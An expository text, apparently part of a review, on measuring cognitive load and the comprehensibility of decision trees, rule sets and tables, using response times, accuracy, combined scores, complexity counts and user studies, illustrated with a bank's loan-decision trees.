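Knoben, Alimardani and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Workload Associated with Different Conceptual Modeling Approaches in Information Systems*, used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Thirty students filled in missing information from one of two diagrams of a machine repair business. The researchers divided the strength of fast (beta) waves by the combined strength of two slower kinds (alpha and theta), and found no significant difference between the diagrams at any of 16 electrodes. Students took 8.8 minutes on average with one diagram and 10.5 with the other. This pattern would appear if the second diagram required more work at the same level of load, because more work adds time but doesn't raise an EEG index averaged over the session. But with 15 people per diagram, the evidence is weak. A standard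 t-test on the published means gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference in time, so that difference may also be due to chance.

These measures may not all reflect a single quantity. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) recorded ratings, EEG, heart activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and eye movements while 150 people monitored a simulated unmanned vehicle. Several measures responded to task difficulty, but the researchers could not find a general workload factor behind them. Noise in the instruments is unlikely to fully explain this. In *Psychometric Properties of NASA-TLX and Index of Cognitive Activity*, 38 older adults gave similar ratings two weeks apart (reliability of 0.71 to 0.81), yet the ratings and a pupil-based index correlated only at about 0.3 with an EEG response.

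Time and errors are therefore no worse supported than the alternatives, and they have the advantage that users of the model care about them directly. They are good evidence that one model takes more effort to use than another. Showing that this effort falls on working memory requires a second task, or a comparison in which the number of steps stays the same.

### Choosing between speed and accuracy

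People can decide how careful to be, and this affects both response time and accuracy. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the same tendency in insects, rodents and primates. Answers usually become slower and less accurate when a task gets harder, but slower and *more* accurate when people are more careful, so response time alone can't show whether the task was harder or people were more careful.

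The drift-diffusion model is a widely used mathematical account of how this works for a choice between two answers, such as "grant" and "refuse":

1. The person takes in the question.
2. Evidence for one answer or the other accumulates from moment to moment. It is noisy, so the running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the correct answer.
3. The person settles on an answer when the total reaches one of two boundaries. Sometimes noise carries it to the wrong one.
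4. The person presses the key.

The *drift rate*, v, is the average amount of evidence gained per second, which is lower for harder questions and less able readers. The *boundary separation*, a, is the distance between the two boundaries, which is larger for more careful people. The *non-decision time*, t₀, covers the first and last steps. There is also a starting point, which lies halfway between the boundaries if the person does not favour either answer in advance. With a halfway start and noise of standard size,

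accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

mean response time = t₀ + (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−av)) / (1 + e^(−av))

The following figures, made up for illustration, show what happens when one parameter changes at a time.

| Situation | v | a | t₀ | Accuracy | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 4 | 5 s | 88% | 8.0 s |
| Harder question | 0.3 | 4 | 5 s | 77% | 8.6 s |
| More careful reader | 0.5 | 6 | 5 s | 95% | 10.4 s |
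| Slower answer form | 0.5 | 4 | 7 s | 88% | 10.0 s |

An experimenter who looked only at response time would think the task was harder for the careful reader and with the slow form. Accuracy shows that only the harder question made people worse at the task. Wide boundaries (a large a) keep accuracy high even when the drift rate falls, which could explain why more complex rule sets slowed people down in the experiments by Lage and colleagues but did not clearly make them less accurate.

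In principle, researchers could fit the model to their data and compare drift rates instead of response times, but Vandierendonck points out that this takes more data than most experiments collect. The model is also an awkward fit for tree reading because it describes one decision that builds up gradually. A reader of tree A makes two decisions in a row, and finding that the income is below €30,000 is not in itself evidence for either answer. The model seems more useful here for understanding the effects of instructions and time limits than for measuring load.

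People may also adjust their caution to each model. If all the questions on an easy tree come first, readers may speed up and get careless, then slow down for a harder tree. The easy tree could then end up with more errors. Vandierendonck recommends giving everyone all the conditions in random order, so that a change of pace affects both trees equally. The drawback with models is that readers who switch trees at every question have to find their way around each one again, which adds to the measured response time.

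### When accuracy rises and answers get slower

An experiment in *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows why both measures are necessary. It compared two kinds of tool that write a program from a few examples. Several programs usually fit the examples, so the user has to indicate which one they want. With older tools, the user sees an input, such as a photo, and produces the right output. The new tool presents a multiple-choice question about what the program should do. Eighteen computer science students each worked in three of four subject areas and used both kinds of tool. The order of the areas and the assignment of tools were randomised.

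| Subject | Accuracy: multiple choice | Accuracy: producing outputs | Time: multiple choice | Time: producing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 s | 98.8 s |
| Nested data (JSON) | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 s | 70.5 s |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 s | 38.6 s |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 s | 21.2 s |

In the two image subjects, students took about a fifth longer with multiple choice but got far more answers right. By time alone, multiple choice would look slightly harder. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from guessing, since picking one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time. After correcting for this with the usual formula, (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, accuracy is still 84% for image editing and 90% for image search.

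This apparent speed-accuracy trade-off probably reflects incomplete answers more than greater caution. When students had to label images themselves, they often overlooked or misidentified objects, and overlooking a face saved the time it would have taken to label it.

Response times differed significantly only on the table questions, where multiple choice was 38 seconds faster. Barnaby and colleagues attribute the difference to participants having to type out whole tables in the other format. If they are right, the difference reflects time spent typing more than time spent thinking.

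### Analysing the two measures

Many researchers analyse response times for correct answers only, as Confalonieri and colleagues did, because a wrong answer may have been a guess. This removes some noise but can make a hard model look easier. Suppose half the questions are easy and take 6 seconds, and half are hard and take 14. If people get all the easy ones right but only half of the hard ones, the mean time for correct answers is 8.7 seconds, compared with 10 for all answers. The more often people fail on the hard questions, the faster they seem to be, so accuracy has to be reported alongside the times.

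Response times also have a long tail, because some answers take minutes but none can take less than zero seconds. For one group of trees, Confalonieri and colleagues report a mean of 43 seconds with a standard deviation of 61. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the slowest answers. For example, times of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 70 seconds have a mean of 20 seconds, which isn't close to any of them. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 11.6 seconds.

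Taking logarithms compares response times by ratio rather than by difference, which can change the conclusion. If codes double the reading time from 3 to 6 seconds for a one-question tree and from 6 to 12 seconds for tree A, the increases are 3 and 6 seconds, but they are equal on the log scale. A researcher using Sternberg's method would find an interaction between the codes and the number of questions in seconds but not in log seconds, and the method's reasoning applies to seconds.

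Some people are slower at everything, so researchers can centre the data by subtracting each person's mean. If one reader takes 6 and 9 seconds on two trees and another takes 16 and 19, both end up with −1.5 and +1.5, which shows that each took 3 seconds longer on the second tree. Centring requires everyone to use both models, because if each person saw only one, subtracting their mean would also remove the difference between the models.

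A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of data. For response time, a simple version is

log(time) = b₀ + b₁ × complexity + u_person + error

Here b₁ is the effect of the model's complexity, which is the same for everyone, and u_person is how much slower or faster a particular person is than average. If b₁ is 0.10, each additional unit of complexity makes answers take about 10.5% longer, since e^0.10 = 1.105. For accuracy, the left side becomes the log of the odds of a correct answer. Confalonieri and colleagues fitted both kinds of model, with a term for each person but none for each tree. Each participant saw only six trees, so the effect of a confusing label in one tree, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of complexity. Adding a term for each tree or question helps prevent this, but estimating it well requires a fair number of trees.

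### One score for both?

Two separate results are awkward when they disagree, and psychologists have proposed several ways of combining them. The oldest is the inverse efficiency score, or IES:

IES = mean time of correct answers / proportion of correct answers

The score is response time divided by the proportion of correct answers, so lower is better. If people take 10 seconds with one model and get 95% right, the score is 10 / 0.95 = 10.5. If they take 7 seconds with another and get 70% right, it is 7 / 0.70 = 10.0. The second model gets the better score even though people make six times as many errors with it.

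This happens because the IES is roughly the time spent per correct answer, so a wrong answer adds only the time spent on it. That makes sense for a puzzle people can retry, but not for a loan decision. When accuracy is high, errors barely affect the score, since dividing the response time by an accuracy between 0.9 and 1 raises it by at most 11%. In the number-comparison experiments of *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, the IES mainly reflected response time. James Townsend and Gregory Ashby, who introduced the score, warned against using it where a speed-accuracy trade-off is likely. Researchers still do so, for example in *2D mental whiteboards*, a study of memory for word order.

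Vandierendonck proposed the linear integrated speed-accuracy score, or LISAS, which adds a penalty for errors to the time:

LISAS = mean time of correct answers + PE × (S_RT / S_PE)

PE is the proportion of errors, and S_RT and S_PE are the standard deviations of a person's times and errors. Their ratio converts errors into seconds. The balanced integration score, or BIS, puts both measures on a common scale and subtracts one from the other:

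BIS = (PC − mean PC) / S_PC − (RT − mean RT) / S_RT

Here the means and standard deviations come from the averages of all the people and conditions, and higher is better. For the same two models, suppose a person's times have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and the averages across people and models vary by 3 seconds and 15 percentage points.

| Score | 10 s, 95% correct | 7 s, 70% correct | Better model |
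|---|---|---|---|
| IES | 10.5 | 10.0 | The fast one |
| LISAS | 10.5 | 10.2 | The fast one |
| BIS | +0.33 | −0.33 | The accurate one |

These results could easily change for reasons unrelated to how serious an error is. If the person's times varied by 5 seconds instead of 4, the accurate model would have the better LISAS, at 10.7 to 10.9. If the averages for accuracy varied by 25 points instead of 15, the models would tie on the BIS.

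Researchers also disagree about whether any of the scores cancels out differences in caution. In Vandierendonck's simulations with the drift-diffusion model, none did. Later simulations contradict this for the BIS. When only caution differed between two conditions, 85% of the simulated experiments showed a significant difference in response time, but only about 7% showed one in the BIS, close to the 5% expected by chance. The later work also found a programming error in the earlier calculation of the BIS. The BIS therefore seems to be the best of the three for removing a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but it still weights time and errors by how much they vary in the sample.

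Someone choosing a model can decide directly how much extra time is worth spending to prevent an error. If the times in the example hold for all answers, the accurate model takes 300 seconds longer over 100 applicants and prevents 25 errors, which is 12 seconds per error prevented. A bank would almost certainly accept that much extra time.

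## How are syntactic complexity scores calculated?

Most syntactic complexity scores come from counting parts of a model, and they can rank the same two models differently. To compare them, suppose that the bank is also considering tree B, which rearranges the three questions of tree A:

- Is the applicant's yearly income above €30,000?
  - Yes: grant.
  - No: does someone guarantee the loan?
    - No: refuse.
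    - Yes: has the applicant missed a loan payment in the past two years?
      - Yes: refuse.
      - No: grant.

Tree B is shaped like a chain, with leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3, whereas all the leaves of tree A are at depth 2. The trees also make different decisions. Someone who earns €40,000 and missed a payment last year gets a loan under tree B but not under tree A.

### Counting the parts

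| Count | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 4 | 4 |
| Nodes (questions and leaves) | 7 | 7 |
| Depth (questions on the longest path) | 2 | 3 |
| Branching factor (answers to each question) | 2 | 2 |

A tree of yes-or-no questions with L leaves always has L − 1 questions and therefore 2L − 1 nodes, so counting its nodes gives no more information than counting its leaves.

Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, set out the usual counts for other kinds of model. For a rule set, they count the rules and the conditions in each rule, and for a linear model, they count the non-zero weights. They also suggest measuring how large the weights are, but multiplying every weight and the cut-off by ten would raise that measure without changing any decision. For a formula, researchers can count the operators,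 such as "and" or "+", and how often variables occur.

Tree B can take all of these forms:

- **Rule set:** grant if income is above €30,000; grant if someone guarantees the loan and the applicant has missed no payment; otherwise refuse. This has two rules with three conditions in all, plus a default.
- **Linear model:** give 2 points for an income above €30,000, 1 for a guarantor and 1 for a clean payment record, and grant the loan at 2 points or more. This has three non-zero coefficients.
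- **Formula:** high income or (guarantor and clean record). This has three variables and two operators.

Tree A needs four conditions as a rule set. Its formula, "(high income and clean record) or (not high income and guarantor)", has four occurrences of variables and four operators. Tree B is deeper but has a shorter rule set and formula, so which one counts as simpler depends on whether the bank writes them as trees, rule sets or formulas.

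A count can also miss complexity inside a node. Some algorithms build trees with "m-of-n" questions, such as "are at least two of these three true: high income, guarantor, clean record?" A tree with only that question has two leaves, while a tree that checks one condition at a time needs six to make the same decisions. Confalonieri and colleagues mention the number of symbols in the questions as another possible count, which matters especially for trees with m-of-n questions.

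### Adding up the paths

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two scores that depend on how far each leaf is from the root. The simpler one, c1, is the weighted sum of the leaf depths:

c1 = sum over all leaves of (w × d)

Here d is the depth of a leaf and w is its weight. If every weight is 1, tree A scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 and tree B scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9.

The other score, c2, replaces the depth with the sum of the branching factors along the path:

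c2 = sum over all leaves of (w × sum of b along the path)

Here b is the number of possible answers to a question on the path. All the questions in trees A and B have two answers, so c2 is twice c1, or 16 for A and 18 for B. The scores differ more when questions have many answers. Suppose a tree asks only which of four income bands the applicant is in. It has four leaves at depth 1, so its c1 is 4, half that of tree A, but its c2 is 16, the same as tree A's. c2 seems to describe readers' work better if they look through all the answers before choosing one, while c1 seems better if they go straight to the right answer.

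The weights let a bank decide which leaves matter most. Weighting each leaf by the share of applicants who end there makes c1 the mean number of questions per applicant. A bank can also give more weight to an important output. For example, a bank that has to justify its refusals could count only the "refuse" leaves.

| Weight of each leaf | c1 for tree A | c1 for tree B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every leaf | 8 | 9 |
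| Share of cases, if 25% end at each leaf | 2 | 2.25 |
| Share of cases, if 70% end at B's first leaf and 10% at each other leaf | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 for "refuse", 0 for "grant" | 4 | 5 |

The order reverses in the third row because most applicants earn more than €30,000 and tree B needs only one question for them. Tree A takes two questions for everyone. B has the lower mean whenever more than 40% of cases end at its first leaf and the rest are spread evenly over its other leaves.

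However, weighting by cases can make a very long tree look simple. If each question in a chain settles half of the remaining cases, the mean depth stays below 2 even with 50 questions, so the chain would score better than tree A. That may be reasonable if staff only classify applicants, but an auditor checking the whole model would face 51 leaves instead of four. In the tree survey, a plain count of leaves matched people's ratings even more closely than c1 and c2 did, so their added detail doesn't guarantee a better measure.

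### Combining leaves and branches

Confalonieri and colleagues combined two counts into one score, partly to help decide when to stop extracting a tree from a neural network:

U(n, b) = α × n/k + (1 − α) × b/k²

Here n is the number of leaves, b is a count of branches, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets their relative weight. The constant k is 5, a coefficient from a regression on the results of Piltaver and colleagues. With α = 0.5, each extra leaf adds 0.1 to the score and each extra branch adds 0.02.

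The definition of b is ambiguous. The original conference paper and the journal version (Confalonieri, Weyde and Besold, 2021) both define it as the number of branches on the paths from the root to all the leaves, but paths can share branches. In tree A, for example, the branch from the income question to the payment question leads to two leaves. If each branch counts once, b is 6 for both trees. If each branch counts once for every path it is on, b is 8 for tree A and 9 for tree B, the same as their unweighted c1. b could also mean c2, since the formula builds on the tree survey.

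| How b is counted | b for A and B | U for tree A (α = 0.5) | U for tree B (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each branch once | 6 and 6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Once for each path | 8 and 9 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| As c2 | 16 and 18 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The choice matters little for such small trees but more for large ones. A tree of yes-or-no questions with 1,024 leaves at depth 10 scores about 143 if each branch counts once and 307 if it counts once for each path that includes it. Confalonieri and colleagues report a score of 5.9 for loan trees learned directly from data and 2.89 for loan trees extracted from a neural network by the standard method. Comparing another tree with these figures requires knowing both α and the rule for counting b.

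### Including what the reader knows

Lalor and Guo calculate their *cognitive complexity* score, which takes account of what the users already know, in four steps:

1. Draw the algorithm as a control-flow graph, a diagram of the steps that a computer carries out and the order in which it does so. Three structures are enough to draw any algorithm: one step after another, a choice between steps, and repetition of a step.
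2. List the operations that the users already know, and merge any part of the graph that they would recognise as one operation.
3. Take out the choices and loops, and mark each operation with the conditions under which it applies. A loop over a whole list adds nothing, since people can think of "all items" as one idea.
4. Calculate the score:

cognitive complexity = sum over all operations of e^(C + P + 1)

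C is the number of conditions that apply to an operation, P is the number of operations that feed directly into it, and the 1 stands for the operation itself. The exponent is therefore the number of things a person has to consider together.

One of their examples is calculating a shop's revenue from a list of prices and quantities. A reader who knows only basic arithmetic multiplies each price by its quantity, which scores e, and then adds the products, which scores e² because the addition uses the results of the multiplication. A reader who knows more mathematics sees the whole calculation as one operation, the dot product.

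| Task | Reader who knows basic arithmetic | Reader who knows dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | e + e² = 10.1 | e = 2.7 |
| Only items priced above $10 | e² + e³ = 27.5 | e² = 7.4 |
| Only those that also sold more than 100 units | e³ + e⁴ = 74.7 | e³ = 20.1 |

Each condition multiplies the score by e, or about 2.7. Lalor and Guo chose an exponential function because they expect cognitive load to rise faster than the number of interacting items, but accept that other such functions could replace it. The choice can change which algorithm looks simpler. One operation with three things to consider scores e³ = 20.1, slightly more than seven separate operations with one each (7e = 19.0). With powers of 2 instead of e, the scores are 8 and 14, so the single operation looks much easier.

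Their examples are calculations, so applying the score to a decision tree takes some interpretation. One way is to treat the output at each leaf as an operation and the answers on the path to it as its conditions. Tree A then scores 4e³ = 80.3, and tree B scores e² + e³ + 2e⁴ = 136.7. B's score is 70% higher than A's, compared with 12.5% for unweighted c1, because the exponential function gives much more weight to B's two deepest leaves.

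Prior knowledge could reverse this ranking. Suppose the bank's staff already use the term "sound guarantee" for an applicant with a guarantor and a clean payment record. For them, the last two questions of tree B become one, which leaves three outputs with one, two and two conditions. The score falls to e² + 2e³ = 47.6, well below tree A's, although the printed tree still has four leaves.

It is hard to find out what people know. When Lalor and Guo compared two methods of predicting how a user will rate a film, they defined two groups of readers by the content of American exams. The high-school exam does not cover vector multiplication, but the test for graduate study in mathematics does. A method that adjusts an average rating for the user and the film scored 172 for both groups. A method that averages the ratings of similar users scored 360 for the high-school exam group and 259 for the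 other. But a person may have forgotten most of what an exam covered, and exams are little help in judging whether a loan officer knows the term "sound guarantee".

Lalor and Guo note that these results agree with the common view that the first method is easier to understand. This agreement is weak support for the score, because the score is a formative measure and would be the same however people performed in an experiment. They also propose that regulators could set a maximum score, for readers with a high-school education, for algorithms used in loan decisions. Such a limit would protect borrowers only if people understand algorithms with lower scores better.

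### Why researchers still rely on counts

Counts are still common in recent work on models that people are meant to read. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) measured complexity by the number of rules, the average number of conditions per rule and the total number of conditions. These counts don't reflect their preference for conditions such as "age is high" over arbitrary cut-offs such as "age is below 45.7", or their avoidance of negated conditions, which they consider harder to interpret.

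In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counts the conditions a reviewer must read to check a whole model, and the mean number the model uses per prediction. For a single tree, these equal unweighted c1 and c1 weighted by cases, respectively. Across twelve datasets, most of them medical, Krishnamoorthy's own method needed 72 conditions on average. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, needed 1,773. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a curve for each fact and for some pairs of facts, needed 13,597.

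The last figure probably overstates the work for a person because it counts every small step in a curve, while people can look at the curve as a whole. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the counts measure a reviewer's workload but leave out how hard each condition is to understand and how familiar the subject is.

An obvious reason to use counts anyway is that testing people takes time. The benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 methods on 216 datasets and involved more than 700,000 training runs. Having one person spend a minute on the model from each run would take almost six years of full-time work. The benchmark uses sparsity and tree size as "structural proxies" because human judgements are subjective and the comparison had to be consistent. Two researchers who count the leaves of the same tree will get the same number, but mean response times will almost always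 differ between groups of participants. This consistency requires a precise rule for counting, which the score U lacks.

Counts can also guide a learning algorithm while it builds a model. For example, an algorithm might look for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + 0.01 × number of leaves

An extra leaf is then worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. Other algorithms set a fixed limit, such as Krishnamoorthy's method, which allows at most 10 trees, each with up to 12 leaves and a depth of up to 8. A reviewer therefore knows before training that the trees will contain no more than 10 × 12 × 8 = 960 conditions, although the model may use some further facts directly.

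When an algorithm uses a score in this way, the choice of score can determine which model people receive. Suppose trees A and B predict repayment equally well. A penalty on the number of leaves is the same for both, while a penalty on unweighted c1 favours tree A. If 70% of applicants earn more than €30,000 and the rest are spread evenly over B's other leaves, a penalty on c1 weighted by cases favours tree B.

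## Do people make better use of smaller trees and tables?

Penalizing a model's size helps users only if they do better with smaller models. Experiments mostly support that assumption, but performance also depends on the model's format and on which part of it people must read to answer a question.

### Tables compared with trees and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, trees of yes-or-no questions, propositional rules and oblique rules. Each condition in a propositional rule tests one fact, as in the rules for tree A. A condition in an oblique rule multiplies several facts by weights, adds the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. The points version of tree B, for example, is a single oblique rule. It would rank as the simplest version of tree B by number of conditions,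 although the reader has to do arithmetic to use it.

The participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements about a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues found that the students answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables. In a vote after the test, the students clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

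According to Piltaver and colleagues' summary of the results, larger models made the students less accurate, slower and less confident. The students also found logical questions, such as checking a statement, considerably harder than classifying a case. The results gave only limited support to the idea that the best format depends on the task.

As a decision table, tree A looks like this:

| Income above €30,000? | Missed a payment? | Guarantor? | Output |
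|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | – | Refuse |
| Yes | No | – | Grant |
| No | – | Yes | Grant |
| No | – | No | Refuse |

In a table, every applicant fits exactly one row and each fact has its own column, so the reader always knows where to look for it. In a list of rules, the same fact may come first in one rule and last in the next. This difference probably explains part of the tables' advantage. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes a crowdsourced experiment that compared rules whose facts lined up from one rule to the next with rules whose facts did not. Lining them up greatly reduced response time without reducing accuracy. Replacing symbols with graphics also saved time, but less. Rules that line up this way are almost a table, so a bank that prefers rules could probably gain some of the benefit by lining up their facts.

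The advantage of tables may shrink when a model uses many facts. A table that lists every combination of ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 rows, and merging rows helps only if many facts are irrelevant to many cases. A tree can leave out combinations that differ only in irrelevant facts from the start.

### Why a larger model can seem easier

Also in 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students for their opinions instead of testing their performance. According to Piltaver and colleagues, 50 students compared pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. They judged trees more comprehensible than rules and tended to judge complex models less comprehensible than simple ones.

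But the link between size and opinion held only in some cases. Piltaver and colleagues suspect that students rated some of the simple trees lower because the trees contradicted what they already knew. Suppose the bank cuts tree A down to the income question, so that everyone earning above €30,000 gets a loan and nobody else does. Anyone can use this tree, but a loan officer who expects missed payments to count may find it puzzling. Adding the payment question would make the tree larger but more sensible to that officer.

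Automatic simplification can cause this problem. Piltaver and colleagues needed small trees for their survey, but shrinking a larger one gave unnatural results because the data contained 41 mammals and only 4 amphibians. They instead built the small trees from fewer facts, chosen so that each leaf held one class of animals or several similar ones.

People also seem to find long rules at least as convincing as short ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people on a crowdsourcing site. Each participant saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases, and said which was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, quality of life in cities and film ratings. Participants showed no preference for the shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they weakly preferred the longer ones.

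This experiment measured plausibility, so it does not show that long rules are easier to apply. But someone asked which of two models is more understandable, without using either, may well choose the more convincing one. A longer rule can seem more convincing because its extra conditions look like extra reasons. For example, "has a guarantor, a steady job and a clean record" sounds like a better case for a loan than "has a guarantor", even though it takes three checks instead of one.

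### Four tasks with trees about animals

The 2016 tree survey by Piltaver and colleagues measured people's performance and collected their opinions. It had 98 questions and 69 participants. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, depths of 2 to 7, and two to four branches at each split. In four of the six tasks, people used a tree to classify an animal, explain what would have to change for a different output, validate a general statement or discover an unusual property.

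| Task | Questions | People | Mean response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 69 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | 18 | 52 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | 23 | 52 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | 8 | 52 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The other 19 questions asked for opinions about whole trees.

After correcting for guessing, accuracy is about 97% for classifying and 92% for validating. The gap looks smaller without the correction because guesses are right far more often with yes-or-no statements than with seven classes of animal. Validating was slightly faster than classifying.

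In every task except classify, accuracy stayed constant on the questions that people answered quickly and began to fall on those that took longer than about 10 seconds. The classify questions were so easy that Piltaver and colleagues attributed the few errors to random slips.

### The path matters more than the size

Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf that a reader must reach to answer a question. It can vary within the same tree. In tree B, which has four leaves, it is 1 for an applicant with a high income, because the first answer leads straight to a leaf, and 3 for an applicant with a low income and a guarantor.

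To isolate the effect of question depth, Piltaver and colleagues compared classify questions that differed by one step in depth but had the same number of leaves and branching factor. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's times on two questions and so allows for people who are slow at everything. Greater depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 tests. It also increased the rated difficulty of the question in 16 of 18.

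Adding leaves had a weaker effect, slowing people mainly when the question was already deep or when nodes had more than two answers. This makes sense for classifying, because a reader can stop at the first leaf without reading the rest of the tree. The trees for this task had 3–4, 7, or 9–10 leaves, so one more question on the path tended to matter more than about three more leaves elsewhere.

The difference between the two effects was smaller for the validating and discovering tasks, which require people to look at more of the tree. People also took longer when questions had more answers, but again only on the harder questions.

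The classify task gives the clearest evidence on the effect of depth because people answered every question with a single menu choice. In the explain task, deeper questions took more clicks, so part of the measured effect of depth comes from using the mouse.

Even in the classify task, the extra time may reflect more steps rather than a higher cognitive load at any one moment, since at each node people had to look up another fact in an alphabetical list of ten. The difficulty ratings can't distinguish between these explanations because they partly measured speed. In the version of the scale that Piltaver and colleagues published with the trial, "very easy" meant answering without any problems in less than 5 seconds.

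Accuracy also tended to fall with question depth in the three harder tasks, but not significantly. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that depth has no effect on errors, because the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the people who get one of the two questions right and the other wrong. Suppose 6 of the 52 people fail only the deeper question and 1 fails only the shallower one. Accuracy is then almost 10 percentage points lower on the deeper question, yet the p-value is 0.125, far from significant even before correcting for multiple tests.

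### Leaf count predicts opinions of a tree

In another task, 52 people rated 11 trees, each with 3 to 10 leaves, from "very easy to comprehend" to "very difficult to comprehend". Piltaver and colleagues then calculated how closely each tree's average rating followed syntactic complexity scores, including their own path-based scores, c1 and c2.

| Score | Correlation with average rating |
|---|---|
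| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| c2, weighted by share of cases | 0.94 |
| c2, unweighted | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| c1, unweighted | 0.74 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 11 trees. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.89 to 0.99 for the number of leaves, 0.65 to 0.97 for unweighted c2, and −0.05 to 0.87 for the depth of the tree. The number of leaves clearly correlates with the average opinion, but the difference between it and c2 could be due to chance. The averages also hide some disagreement, as individual ratings were generally within one point of the average on a five-point scale.

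Piltaver and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between leaf count and people's opinions of how understandable the trees were. This doesn't establish that leaf count measures understandability itself equally well. When the same people used the trees, their response times depended most on the path they had to follow to answer the question.

The two results are compatible because people were judging different things. The best rating was for a tree they felt they could easily remember and explain to someone else without looking at it, and the worst was for one that would be extremely difficult to remember. Every extra leaf makes a tree harder to remember, wherever the leaf is. But people classifying an animal with the tree on the screen do not have to remember the whole tree, and they can ignore most of the leaves.

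Suppose the bank adds five questions to the low-income side of tree B, which raises the number of leaves from four to nine. Staff would probably rate the new tree as harder, but if 70% of applicants earn more than €30,000, staff still need only one question for those applicants. Suppose instead that the bank keeps tree B as it is but starts to receive mostly applicants with low incomes and guarantors. The tree still has four leaves, but the typical case now takes three questions instead of one. If the bank judged the tree by its number of leaves, it would wrongly expect more work for most applicants in the first case and no extra work in the second.

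Leaf count still affected response times on harder questions, and a tree with more leaves usually has some deeper ones. Leaf count is a reasonable guide to how hard a modest-sized tree is to learn or check as a whole, but a poor guide to how long people will need for a particular case. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top of a tree, which can shorten the typical path without removing any leaves.

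### Comparing trees side by side

The same 52 people also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the two were equally comprehensible and 3 meant one was much more comprehensible than the other. Most of the drawings in the survey came from Orange, a data-mining program. Piltaver and colleagues compared them with drawings from another program, Weka, and with plain text.

| Comparison | Version that people preferred | Average strength of preference |
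|---|---|---|
| Plain text or Orange drawing | Orange drawing | 2.31 |
| 10 leaves or 4 leaves | 4 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningless or meaningful names | Meaningful names | 1.54 |
| Weka drawing or Orange drawing | Orange drawing | 1.1 |
| Random layout or short branches on the left | Short branches on the left | 0.56 |
| Depth of 2 or 4, both with 9 leaves | No clear preference | 0.15 |

Drawing the tree instead of printing it as text affected opinions more than removing six leaves did. Measures such as the number of leaves, the number of nodes or the depth cannot capture this effect, because the text and the drawing contain the same tree. However, each line of the table is based on a single pair of trees. People had also seen Orange drawings throughout the survey, which the researchers acknowledge may have biased them in favour of Orange.

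A deep tree can also have shallow leaves, which may explain why people showed no preference between depths of 2 and 4 even though question depth strongly affected response time. If every question in the two trees has three possible answers, all the leaves of the shallower tree are at depth 2, while those of the deeper one range from 1 to 4 and average 2.7. Depending on the animal, the deeper tree can take twice as many questions as the shallower one or half as many.

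People disagreed about the branching factor, which is the number of answers per question. When they compared two trees with 9 leaves, one with two answers per question and one with three, 42% saw little or no difference. The rest had clear preferences, split evenly between the two trees. An average would hide this disagreement, and a learning algorithm that always favoured one kind of tree would suit only some of its users.

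### Negated statements

In the validate task, negation had a larger effect than question depth, leaf count or branching factor. People took longer to check negated statements, made more mistakes and rated the questions as harder. For tree A, a statement and its negated version could be "applicants with a low income and a guarantor get a loan" and "applicants with a low income and a guarantor do not get a loan", which both lead to the same leaf.

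Piltaver and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid negation in models whenever possible. This is plausible, but they tested negation only in the statements that people checked against a tree, and did not compare trees with and without negated conditions. If negation has the same effect within a tree, a count of conditions would miss it, because "guarantor" and "no guarantor" each count as one condition.

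### Experts and students

Twenty-six informatics students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists answered all the questions. The students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining, and the experts had doctorates in it.

On the classify task, experts had a median response time of 13 seconds and got 99% of the answers right. Students took about 2 seconds longer and were three times as likely to make a mistake, although the best students did as well as some of the best experts. The gap in accuracy was wider on the explain task, where experts got 96% right and students 83%, and widest on the discover task. The two groups did equally well on the validate task.

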